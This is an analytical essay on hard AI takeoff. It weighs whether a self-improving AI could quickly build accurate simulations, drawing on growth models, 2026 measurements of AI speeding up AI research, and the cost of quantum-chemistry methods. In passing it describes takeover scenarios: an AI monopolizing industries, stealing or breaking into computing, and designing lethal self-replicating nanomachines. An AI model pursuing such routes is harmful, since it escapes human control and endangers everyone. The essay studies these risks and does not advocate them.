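# Hard takeoff and the claim that a self-improving AI would soon be able to build accurate simulations

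## What the claim says and why it is made

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise in the ability of artificial intelligence, from roughly human level to far beyond it, within minutes, days or at most months. People who study the risks of AI have argued for decades about whether one could happen, mostly because such a fast rise would leave no time to notice mistakes and correct them. They also debate what an AI could calculate once the rise was under way.

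Several arguments about advanced AI assume that it can do a great deal of calculation. In one, an AI designs a self-replicating molecular machine with hardly any laboratory tests. In another, an AI finds out what people want by running detailed models of them. Critics point out that no present system can do either. A common answer is that today's limits hardly matter, because an AI that can improve itself would go through a hard takeoff and within days or months could build simulations as accurate as the argument requires. This answer combines several predictions, some much more plausible than others.

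### Takeoff and its speed

The idea of a takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that one could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

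Good's reasoning doesn't set a timescale. A chain of ever better designers could take a weekend or a century, depending on how long each design takes and how much it improves on the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Good's paragraph at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and recasts it as a question about reinvestment, namely how much more thinking ability a mind gains when it uses what it has to improve itself. The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI systems and the improved systems make the next improvements. Examples include a program rewriting its own code and a company whose models do the research behind its next models.

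In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains that a takeoff is measured from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists Bostrom's three categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

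Other writers use the same words for different lengths of time. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, calls a rise over months or years slow, so an eight-month takeoff is slow by its definition and moderate by Bostrom's. "Hard takeoff", as defined above, covers Bostrom's fast takeoffs and the quickest of his moderate ones. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades. Both terms describe only speed. CeSIA treats continuity, or whether progress is smooth, as a separate question, and a very fast rise can still follow a predictable curve.

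The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts searched history for growth too abrupt to count as slow by a similar test, meaning that output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two likely cases, the later one between 4000 and 3000 BC.

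One of the two measures can rise without the other. An AI might become far more intelligent over a weekend while factories, laboratories and world output carried on as before. People who expect accurate simulations soon after takeoff mostly picture something like this, with the AI's ability rising first and the physical world catching up later.

### Simulation and accuracy

A simulation is a computation that follows a system's states or behavior to predict what the system would do. This definition is deliberately broad. It covers a weather model that moves the atmosphere forward in small time steps, and it also covers a learned surrogate, a model trained on data or on simulations that need a lot of computation, which predicts the result without computing every step. It can even cover thinking. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes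 a firefighter who imagines attaching a rescue harness at different points on a person's body and predicts which points would put dangerous force on the body. Sotala calls this mental simulation and treats it as one of the two main components of expertise, along with pattern recognition.

A simulation is accurate if it is close enough to the real system for a stated purpose, so the standard depends on the purpose. An engineer designing a bridge does not need to know where each atom of the steel will go, and usually makes the bridge stronger than the calculation requires, so modest errors do no harm. A simulated person whose considered opinion is supposed to guide an AI has to meet a much stricter standard, because a small error in character could change the opinion. A simulated world meant to keep an AI unsure whether its surroundings are real has to fool that AI, which may be possible even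 with a good deal of detail missing. Evidence that an AI could meet one of these standards is therefore little evidence that it could meet the other two.

### The four premises

The simulation gap is the distance between what an AI can simulate now and what a given argument needs it to simulate. Written out in full, the case that a hard takeoff would close the gap has four premises:

1. An AI can improve itself, by changing its own software or by doing the research that produces its successors.
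2. The improvements compound quickly, so that a modest advantage over people becomes an enormous one within months at most.
3. The improvements bring the AI more insight, more computing and more data.
4. With enough of these, the AI's simulations become accurate enough for the purpose.

The conclusion is that the simulation gap closes soon after takeoff begins.

The first premise is the least disputed, since AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) identifies how much AI speeds up that work as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and recommends that the leading laboratories monitor it.

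Much more of the argument is about the second. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it at length in 2008, and Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) ("foom" is slang for a hard takeoff). *Why AI may not foom*, an essay from the same circle of writers, accepts that an AI could improve itself but argues that there is a decent chance its intelligence would grow along a smooth exponential curve, or more slowly. In that case, an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers together would progress at the rate they do, and would need decades to double its own intelligence. "Decades" reflects the research pace of an earlier period and looks much too long in 2026. But the reasoning still holds for a shorter period, because an AI that matches the researchers would only work at their speed unless each improvement made the next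 one come sooner. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects more bluntly that scientific and engineering projects do not run on timescales of hours or days. This is a fair description of projects staffed by people, but it has less force against projects staffed by AI systems, except where the work has to wait for something physical.

Premise 3 covers insight, computing and data, which an AI would have to get in different ways. Insight, meaning better algorithms and theories, might come from thought alone. Chips belong to somebody, so an AI that wants more computing has to rent it, earn it, steal it or persuade people to hand it over. Despite its doubts about growth, *Why AI may not foom* takes seriously the risk that the first highly capable AI would quickly monopolize many industries or break into many of the computers on the internet, then use the extra computing to make itself superintelligent.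 Premise 3 also makes the claim uncomfortable to rely on, because an AI with that much insight, computing and data would have a great deal of power to do other things.

A commenter on *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay that disputes Yudkowsky's scenarios, sees a vicious circle because the AI needs vast computing to design nanotechnology from first principles, but needs nanotechnology to build vast computing of its own. The AI could escape this circle, since data centers already exist and approximate methods need far less computing than exact ones. But a defender of premise 3 has to say how the AI would escape it and how long that would take.

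Some people dispute the fourth premise because they think prediction itself has limits. Sotala quotes one of them, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who observes that uncertainty builds up as a forecast reaches further ahead, until more computing no longer helps. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but answers that people may be nowhere near them, so an AI could still go well past human ability, possibly in a short time. Sotala finds it plausible that AI systems could become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks, and concludes that nobody can rule this out. The claim that a self-improving AI *would* soon have the simulations it needs is much stronger.

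No single text is the agreed source of the whole argument. Good gives the first two premises without a timescale, Bostrom gives the timescale, and the step to accurate simulation appears mostly in replies to critics. Sotala's paper comes closest to making the full argument, because it connects a rapid rise in capability with better mental simulation. However, it covers expertise in general and does not try to show that any particular simulation would become possible.

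### Three uses of the claim

The first use concerns technology. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI designs proteins that assemble into tiny machines, which build self-replicating "diamondoid bacteria" that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. If the AI can compute in advance how its designs will behave, it needs few experiments, and people don't get the warning that slow, visible laboratory work would have given them.

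The second concerns human values. Some proposals, called indirect normativity, would give an AI a procedure for finding out what it should value, rather than a list of values. In some versions, the AI simulates people thinking the matter over at length, and must do so accurately enough that the answer is really theirs.

A third group of arguments is about influencing an AI through the possibility that its world is simulated. An AI that cannot tell whether it is in the real world or a simulation may have a reason to behave well, because a simulator might reward or punish it. This reason holds only if someone, perhaps another advanced AI, could run a simulation that convincing.

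Only the first of these has much of a track record to examine. *Making Nanobots* considers the suggestion that an AI could skip experiments because science already has the laws of physics it needs. It accepts that science has these laws, but argues that nobody can use them in practice to simulate a large physical system. Engineers and scientists rely on simplified models fitted to experiments. Even results that physicists say they derive from first principles often leave out details, and experiments then have to justify the omissions.

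One commenter answered that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to conclude that a superintelligence could not predict the shape a protein's chain of amino acids folds into (the protein folding problem). *Contra EY* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky makes a similar point, recalling critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could do it without planet-sized supercomputers. AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, later predicted the shapes of a great many proteins with high accuracy, without a planet-sized computer or a hard takeoff.

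AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that a problem can be solved even when a brute-force calculation would take too much computation. It is weaker evidence that simulation can replace experiments, because it learned from a database of protein structures that experimenters had already measured, and many fields may lack such a database. Another commenter adds that AlphaFold 2 still makes a significant number of errors, with low confidence in some regions and more trouble with long loops in the chain. The commenter argues that such errors would accumulate and harm a design that has to work the first time.

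Another problem with answering critics by pointing to a takeoff is that the same answer can be given to any objection of the form "an AI could not calculate this". To test the answer, one has to ask exactly what is missing in each case.

### The four parts of the simulation gap

What is missing may be computing, usable equations or models, data on the starting state, or a way of checking the result against reality.

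Computing is the part people usually have in mind. An exact quantum-mechanical calculation for a large group of atoms would take far longer than anyone could wait. More chips help, and so do cleverer methods. Density functional theory, for example, works with the overall density of the electrons instead of their full joint state, and gives fairly accurate results for many molecules in a small fraction of the time.

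The equations or models are a separate matter, because engineers cannot always use a correct theory. A commenter on *Making Nanobots* quotes the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who remarks that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks, then use the measured number in calculations that work very well for bridges and cars. There is not even an agreed set of equations for human societies.

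A forecast requires knowledge of a system's starting state as well as the physical laws that describe how it changes. Weather forecasters can observe only a small part of the atmosphere, and Sotala notes that their initial errors grow until the forecast loses its value. Scientists call this growth of tiny errors chaos. The need for a starting state is easier to see when simulating a person, because a perfect general theory of brains would not contain anyone's memories.

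The last step is to check the simulation, since its errors may not be obvious. Some checks need no new experiment, because a researcher can compare a fast method's results with those of a slower method known to be accurate, or with published measurements such as how water's temperature changes as it absorbs heat. If nobody has ever built the kind of machine being simulated, there may be nothing to compare the results with until somebody does.

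Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept a version of this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their analogy, a shopper spends two hours riding a horse to the store and back, and one hour in the store. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the store remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. Waiting for experimental results is like the hour in the store. But they argue that a fast thinker can shorten the wait too, by getting more out of old data, finding quicker tests or running many tests in parallel. They expect the need for experiments to slow an AI much less than most people suppose, though they do not say that it would vanish.

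The goods in premise 3 correspond fairly closely to the first three parts of the gap. Computing meets the need for computing, insight helps with the models, and data helps establish the starting state. None of the goods corresponds directly to checking. Insight and existing data are enough for some of the checking, but the rest requires laboratory work, which can go only as fast as the equipment and materials allow.

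## How self-improvement could compound

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain requires. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Once the AI supplies most of it, every gain in its intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain, which is largely why Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was less likely than a faster one.

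The formula can't predict much by itself, because nobody has a unit for either quantity, and anyone can explain any outcome afterwards by adjusting the recalcitrance. But it turns the second premise into the definite question of whether the effort grows faster than the difficulty as AI improves. Economists who study innovation have a model that makes this at least roughly measurable.

### A model of the feedback loop

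*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study by Forethought, a nonprofit that researches the effects of advanced AI, introduces the model with a toy example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The two researchers then need three months to reach the next doubling, and the resulting four need four and a half months to reach the one after. Each doubling takes longer than the last, which the study calls a fizzle.

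Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. This is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone, without more chips. The two cases differ in whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the last.

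In the general version, A is the level of the software, measured so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful thinking. E is research effort. The model is

(dA/dt)/A = c·E^λ·A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the software, and c sets the overall speed. The exponent λ, usually between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the work done if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β describes how quickly new improvements get harder to find. In Bostrom's terms, E^λ corresponds to optimization power and A^β to recalcitrance.

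The returns parameter r is λ/β. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (This is exact if λ is 1. For smaller λ it holds when effort grows at a steady percentage rate.)

Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A, because better software means more or better researchers. Putting A in place of E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Since β equals λ/r, the exponent β−λ equals λ(1/r − 1), so each doubling takes

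2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer.

The table shows the results for λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Five doublings (32-fold gain) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 186 months | over 500 years |
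| 0.9 | 1.08 | 35 months | 87 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 27 months | 46 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 17 months | 20 months |

With r = 2, the first five doublings take 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months. With r = 0.5, they take 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 months. A smaller λ reduces both the acceleration in the first case and the slowdown in the second. With r = 2 and λ = 0.5, for example, the five doublings take a total of 22 months instead of 17.

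Even 17 months is too slow for a hard takeoff, unless human-level and far superhuman ability are only two or three doublings apart. The length of the first doubling matters as much as r does. Forethought guesses that full automation might cut it to a month or two, since a company could run so many AI researchers at once. With r = 2 and a first doubling of one month, five doublings take less than three months. A quick start makes a large difference even in a fizzle. In one of Forethought's examples, with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months.

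If r = 2 and the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20.5 months. No real AI could achieve this, because a given set of chips can perform only so many operations a second and any task needs some minimum number of operations. Software for those chips therefore has a best possible level, near which further research gains almost nothing and r falls toward zero. Practical limits would probably matter sooner, since the twentieth doubling would have to take about six hours, less time than it takes to train a large model. The infinite result therefore shows only that r cannot stay constant forever. Forethought sees no reason for the limit on software to lie just above human level. It points out that the first AI able to automate research will probably need far more computation for its training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a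 lot of room for improvement.

### Estimating r

People can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because human researchers face diminishing returns too. Forethought estimates it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice while cumulative effort doubles once, r is 2.

Efficiency here means how little computing a program needs to reach a given standard. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval: five to 14 months). A rougher analysis found that the cost of *running* such models halved every 3.6 months. Forethought settled on a halving time of about six months for both training and running.

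Research effort is harder to measure, so Epoch used the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in. This gave an r of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that trial-and-error learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Forethought then raised the figure by up to a factor of two to account for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as tools and prompts that get more out of a finished model. It thought another factor of two was plausible for new abilities, which efficiency measures largely miss. This brought its best guess to about 1 to 4. It then lowered the estimate to about 0.5 to 2 because all the historical data come from years when computing grew quickly, while a software intelligence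 explosion would be limited to the chips available at its start.

The final range therefore spans the whole table, from a gain that takes over 15 years to one that takes a year and a half. The adjustments may well be reasonable, but they are judgments, and the answer depends on them because they are larger than the gap between the measured 1.4 and the critical value of 1.

The reduction for fixed chips reflects the first of two obstacles the study examines, which is that researchers need computing to test their ideas. Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the computing each test needs, and that small tests can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Forethought adds that a huge workforce of AI researchers could catch mistakes before running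 an experiment, or stop it as soon as the result was clear. These replies work well if small experiments are informative, but they are weaker if the important experiments must be about as large as the biggest training runs, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a few of those at a time, however good the software gets.

Some algorithms improve efficiency only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines how this affects r. Suppose a company's 2026 model used 3 × 10^25 operations in training, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it. The new algorithms look more than three times as efficient, but some of that gain may depend on the company having also tripled its computing. With only the 2025 amount of computing, the 2026 algorithms might be just 2.5 times as efficient. On these invented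 numbers, correcting for scale lowers r by about a quarter. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because he guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, and computing grows little in between. Only the companies could confirm this, and he asks them to publish the data.

The second obstacle is the time it takes to train a new model, which can be months. If r = 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the fifth takes only six weeks, so a company whose training runs last two months would already be too slow to keep up. Forethought answers that some improvements need no new training run, and that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, the next run could take a third of the time and still produce a model with ten times as much effective training. Forethought concludes that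 long runs would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That seems right, but a delay matters a great deal to the claim that takeoff would take only days or months.

Forethought considers an explosion at least fairly likely if the stock of chips stays fixed and people do not prevent it, but says nobody can be confident either way.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano on speed

The older dispute about takeoff speed was mostly about r, though the participants did not use the symbol. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that when an AI's gains feed back into its own design, the process should either stall or run away. A soft takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a narrow keyhole.

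The model partly supports Yudkowsky. Only r = 1 gives steady growth, and any other value eventually departs from it, but this can take a long time. In the table, a thousandfold gain takes several years at both r = 0.9 and r = 1.1. The range of r that gives gradual growth is therefore wider than he suggested, unless the first doubling is very short.

Yudkowsky's other main argument, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, comes from evolution. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same basic design, yet people can do far more than chimpanzees. Natural selection made this change without foresight and apparently without hitting steep diminishing returns, so Yudkowsky argues that deliberate design should do at least as well.

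In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano replies that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not for technological ability, so simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for a long time. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities and make the easy improvements as they find them. This greatly weakens the evolutionary argument for a sudden jump. It is less effective against the claim that returns stay high beyond human level, since a search aimed at useful abilities could find those returns too.

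Unlike Yudkowsky, Hanson doubted that a single project could bring about much faster growth alone. Humanity had already moved to much faster growth twice, with farming and with industry, and he thought another such change might give an economy that doubles within weeks or months. But in his view, most ability comes from a huge number of small innovations spread across many organizations, which buy from and copy one another, so a team with one clever design would not outgrow everybody else put together. In the model's terms, A and E would describe a whole industry, and a high r would help many competitors at once.

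Christiano argues that progress will be continuous because a worse version of any invention usually comes first. Before an AI can do all of AI research, an earlier one will do much of it fairly badly, and companies will use it as soon as it is profitable. AI progress should then speed up *before* full automation, and people would see the acceleration coming. This does not imply that r is below 1, because the growth equation describes a smooth curve for every value of r, including those that lead to an explosion. Christiano's argument is about when the acceleration starts and how much warning it gives, and he expects the later stages to be very fast by ordinary standards.

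### AI's effect on AI research so far

Christiano's prediction is the easiest to check, and the early evidence was against it. In a trial in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models do speed up such programmers, though METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable.

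Much stronger evidence came in November 2026, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The main public measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4.

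*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic then published documents with two of its models that put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in one and about 1.7 times in the other. Some of the later increase came from counting models that Anthropic had not released.

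The assessment is hard to check from outside. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of what remains concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than research in general. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed telling the public how much of its research AI systems perform, which would make checking slightly easier.

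Reasoning training, rather than help from AI assistants, may explain why Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems at length. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models show one similar speedup, so the company may have got the same benefit from the same method a year later.

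METR agrees that factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is about what one would expect if nostalgebraist were right, since the rest of the industry had sped up earlier. METR says the gap could also exist because Anthropic's older scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The public evidence makes it reasonable to believe that AI now speeds up AI research substantially, but it is too weak to be sure that the factor is two. Whatever their cause, the two separate jumps also fit Hanson's picture of competitors who learn the same things at different times.

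El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in the 60 years since Good's paper. Attempts had produced modest gains that leveled off after a cycle or two, and people had conceived every major design advance. Performance had followed smooth curves with no sign of acceleration, while costs rose. Annual research spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, but the yearly gain on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

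Later events have overtaken some of this, and some of it was weak to begin with. El Louadi calculated the curve with no acceleration from the growth of training compute and a standard rule that links compute to performance, not from test results, so it could not have shown an acceleration caused by better software. The exam has a maximum score, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. Rising costs do show diminishing returns, but every version of the growth model already includes those, and the dispute is about how steep they are. The point about human control has held up better. METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is different from doing it without people. One extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes doesn't have Claude leading Anthropic's research until the middle of 2027.

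In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that AI's algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. This is somewhat faster than Forethought assumed, but r also depends on how fast research effort grew. It would be about 2.6 if cumulative effort doubled in a year, and 1 if cumulative effort also grew sixfold.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is good evidence that better software can achieve a great deal without ever larger training runs.

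Kaplan's data also suggest that A, the single software level in the growth equation, combines things that can change separately. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI because of later training. Conversely, METR estimates that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, without a matching acceleration in what they can do. A forecast that extends one of these trends may therefore not hold for another.

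### Whether research labor can replace computing

Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If so, a company with a million AI researchers and no extra chips might have most of them waiting for experiments to run. The shortage of chips would matter less if labor could replace computing.

The simplest assumption, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is that research effort equals labor^α × computing^(1−α). With α = 0.5, the two inputs matter equally, and doubling the labor on the same chips multiplies effort by about 1.4. Adding this to the growth model multiplies r by α, so with α = 0.5 an explosion requires an original r above 2. Forethought's reduction of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 also happens to halve it.

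Other assumptions give more extreme results. If labor replaces computing more easily than this, the number of chips eventually hardly matters. If it replaces computing less easily, effort has a ceiling that more labor can't raise, and the explosion stops whatever r is. In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is true, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model indicated that labor and computing replace each other easily. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the same data indicated that neither can easily replace the other. The result therefore depended on whether small experiments are informative, which is the same uncertainty that weakens Forethought's reply about experiments.

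The 2026 speedup is the first large test, because the supply of research labor at Anthropic accelerated while the growth of computing did not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more labor it would take to double the rate of progress. Software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because part of a model's improvement comes from using more computing. With α = 0.5, this requires four to nine times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra's best guess for the present is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

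In the same calculation, a tenfold increase in labor only doubles overall progress. For the acceleration to continue, the AI workforce has to keep growing fast enough to make up for these diminishing returns.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each step of a loop in which better models supply more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, and the last a little stronger. On the middle step, he argues that a doubling of speed without faster growth in computing rules out the strictest views of the computing bottleneck, on which extra labor would have made little difference. But computing could still become a bottleneck somewhat later, which he always considered more plausible. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely than he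 had thought but could still go either way. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. At that pace, software that now becomes twice as good every six months would become about 30 times better in 10 to 15 months.

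## What accurate simulation costs and how a smarter AI could lower the cost

An AI whose software had become 30 times better might not be able to simulate a system 30 times as large as people can today. The size it could manage depends on how steeply the required computation rises with the size of the system, and for some of the most useful simulations it rises very steeply.

Molecules make a good test case. Physicists have known the relevant equation, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926, and chemists have spent decades looking for approximations that take less computation. Yudkowsky's scenario of self-replicating molecular machines also depends directly on simulating molecules accurately.

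### The cost of a molecule

The energy of a molecule's electrons largely determines whether the molecule holds together and what it reacts with. Calculating that energy exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for all the electrons at once. Electrons repel one another, so the likely position of each depends on the positions of all the others. An exact description therefore needs a number for every combination of positions.

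On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all, describing the state of one electron takes 1,000 numbers. Two electrons take 1,000 × 1,000, because any position of one can go with any position of the other, and N electrons take 1,000^N. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total, so just writing down their state would take 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

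Chemists can greatly reduce this count because electrons are identical and there are better descriptions than a grid, but it still grows exponentially with the number of particles. Describing even a row of N particles with only two possible states each takes 2^N numbers, so each added particle doubles the count.

Density functional theory (DFT) avoids the combinations by working with the electron density, which on the same grid is only 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. In principle, the density determines the lowest energy exactly. In practice, programs replace the real electrons with imaginary ones that don't interact but have the same total density. Each imaginary electron has its own list of numbers, which gets longer as the molecule gets larger. The program has to compare every pair of lists to keep them distinct. With about N² pairs and about N numbers in each list, the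 work grows roughly as N³.

DFT has to approximate one term in the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, because nobody knows its exact form. This term covers the subtler ways in which electrons avoid each other. Users have to choose among hundreds of approximations, often by checking which one works for similar molecules (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*).

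Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which they call chemical accuracy, because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it more than a hundredfold. On a standard collection of 55 chemical tests, Luise and colleagues list weighted average errors from 8.35 kcal/mol for an older, simple approximation to 3.23 kcal/mol for one of the best elaborate ones, whose computing time grows as N⁴.

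The standard high-accuracy method is CCSD(T), a form of coupled cluster theory. It first treats each electron as responding only to the average effect of the others, then corrects the result by including jumps to empty orbitals by one electron, by two and, approximately, by three at a time. For a molecule of size N, there are about N³ ways to choose three electrons and N³ ways to choose three empty orbitals. Each of these N⁶ combinations requires a sum over one more orbital, so the computing time grows as N⁷. CCSD(T) often achieves chemical accuracy, but it leaves out most of the joint behavior of larger groups of electrons. It can fail for molecules in which several arrangements of the electrons are about equally important, as often happens when bonds are half broken.

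### What a thousandfold gain in computing buys

Suppose an AI has a thousand times as much computing power as chemists have now. If the computation required grows as N³, the AI can handle a system ten times as large, because 10³ is 1,000. If it grows as N⁷, the system can be only 2.7 times as large. If it grows as 2^N, the AI can add about ten particles, because 2^10 is 1,024.

| Growth of cost | 1,000 times the computing | 1,000,000 times the computing |
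|---|---|---|
| N³ (DFT) | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
| N⁷ (CCSD(T)) | 2.7 times larger | 7.2 times larger |
| 2^N (exact) | about 10 more particles | about 20 more particles |

On the coarse grid, a thousandfold gain would pay for exactly one more electron.

A better method can help far more than buying more chips. The computation grows as N⁷ for CCSD(T) and as N³ for DFT. For a system of 100 units, N⁷ is 10^14 and N³ is a million, so a method as accurate as CCSD(T) that scaled like DFT would need about 100 million times less computation, if the basic steps took equally long. At 1,000 units the factor would be a trillion, and nobody could buy enough chips to match that.

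This supports the claim that a hard takeoff would close the simulation gap fairly well, because a software intelligence explosion would provide mostly insight, which helps more here than chips do. But the calculation assumes that the method needing less compute is as accurate as the one needing more, which critics mainly doubt.

### An objection from computational physics

One computational physicist, who has made the objection in detail, asks for example how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any given material to within 1%. The band gap is a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines properties such as the color of an LED.

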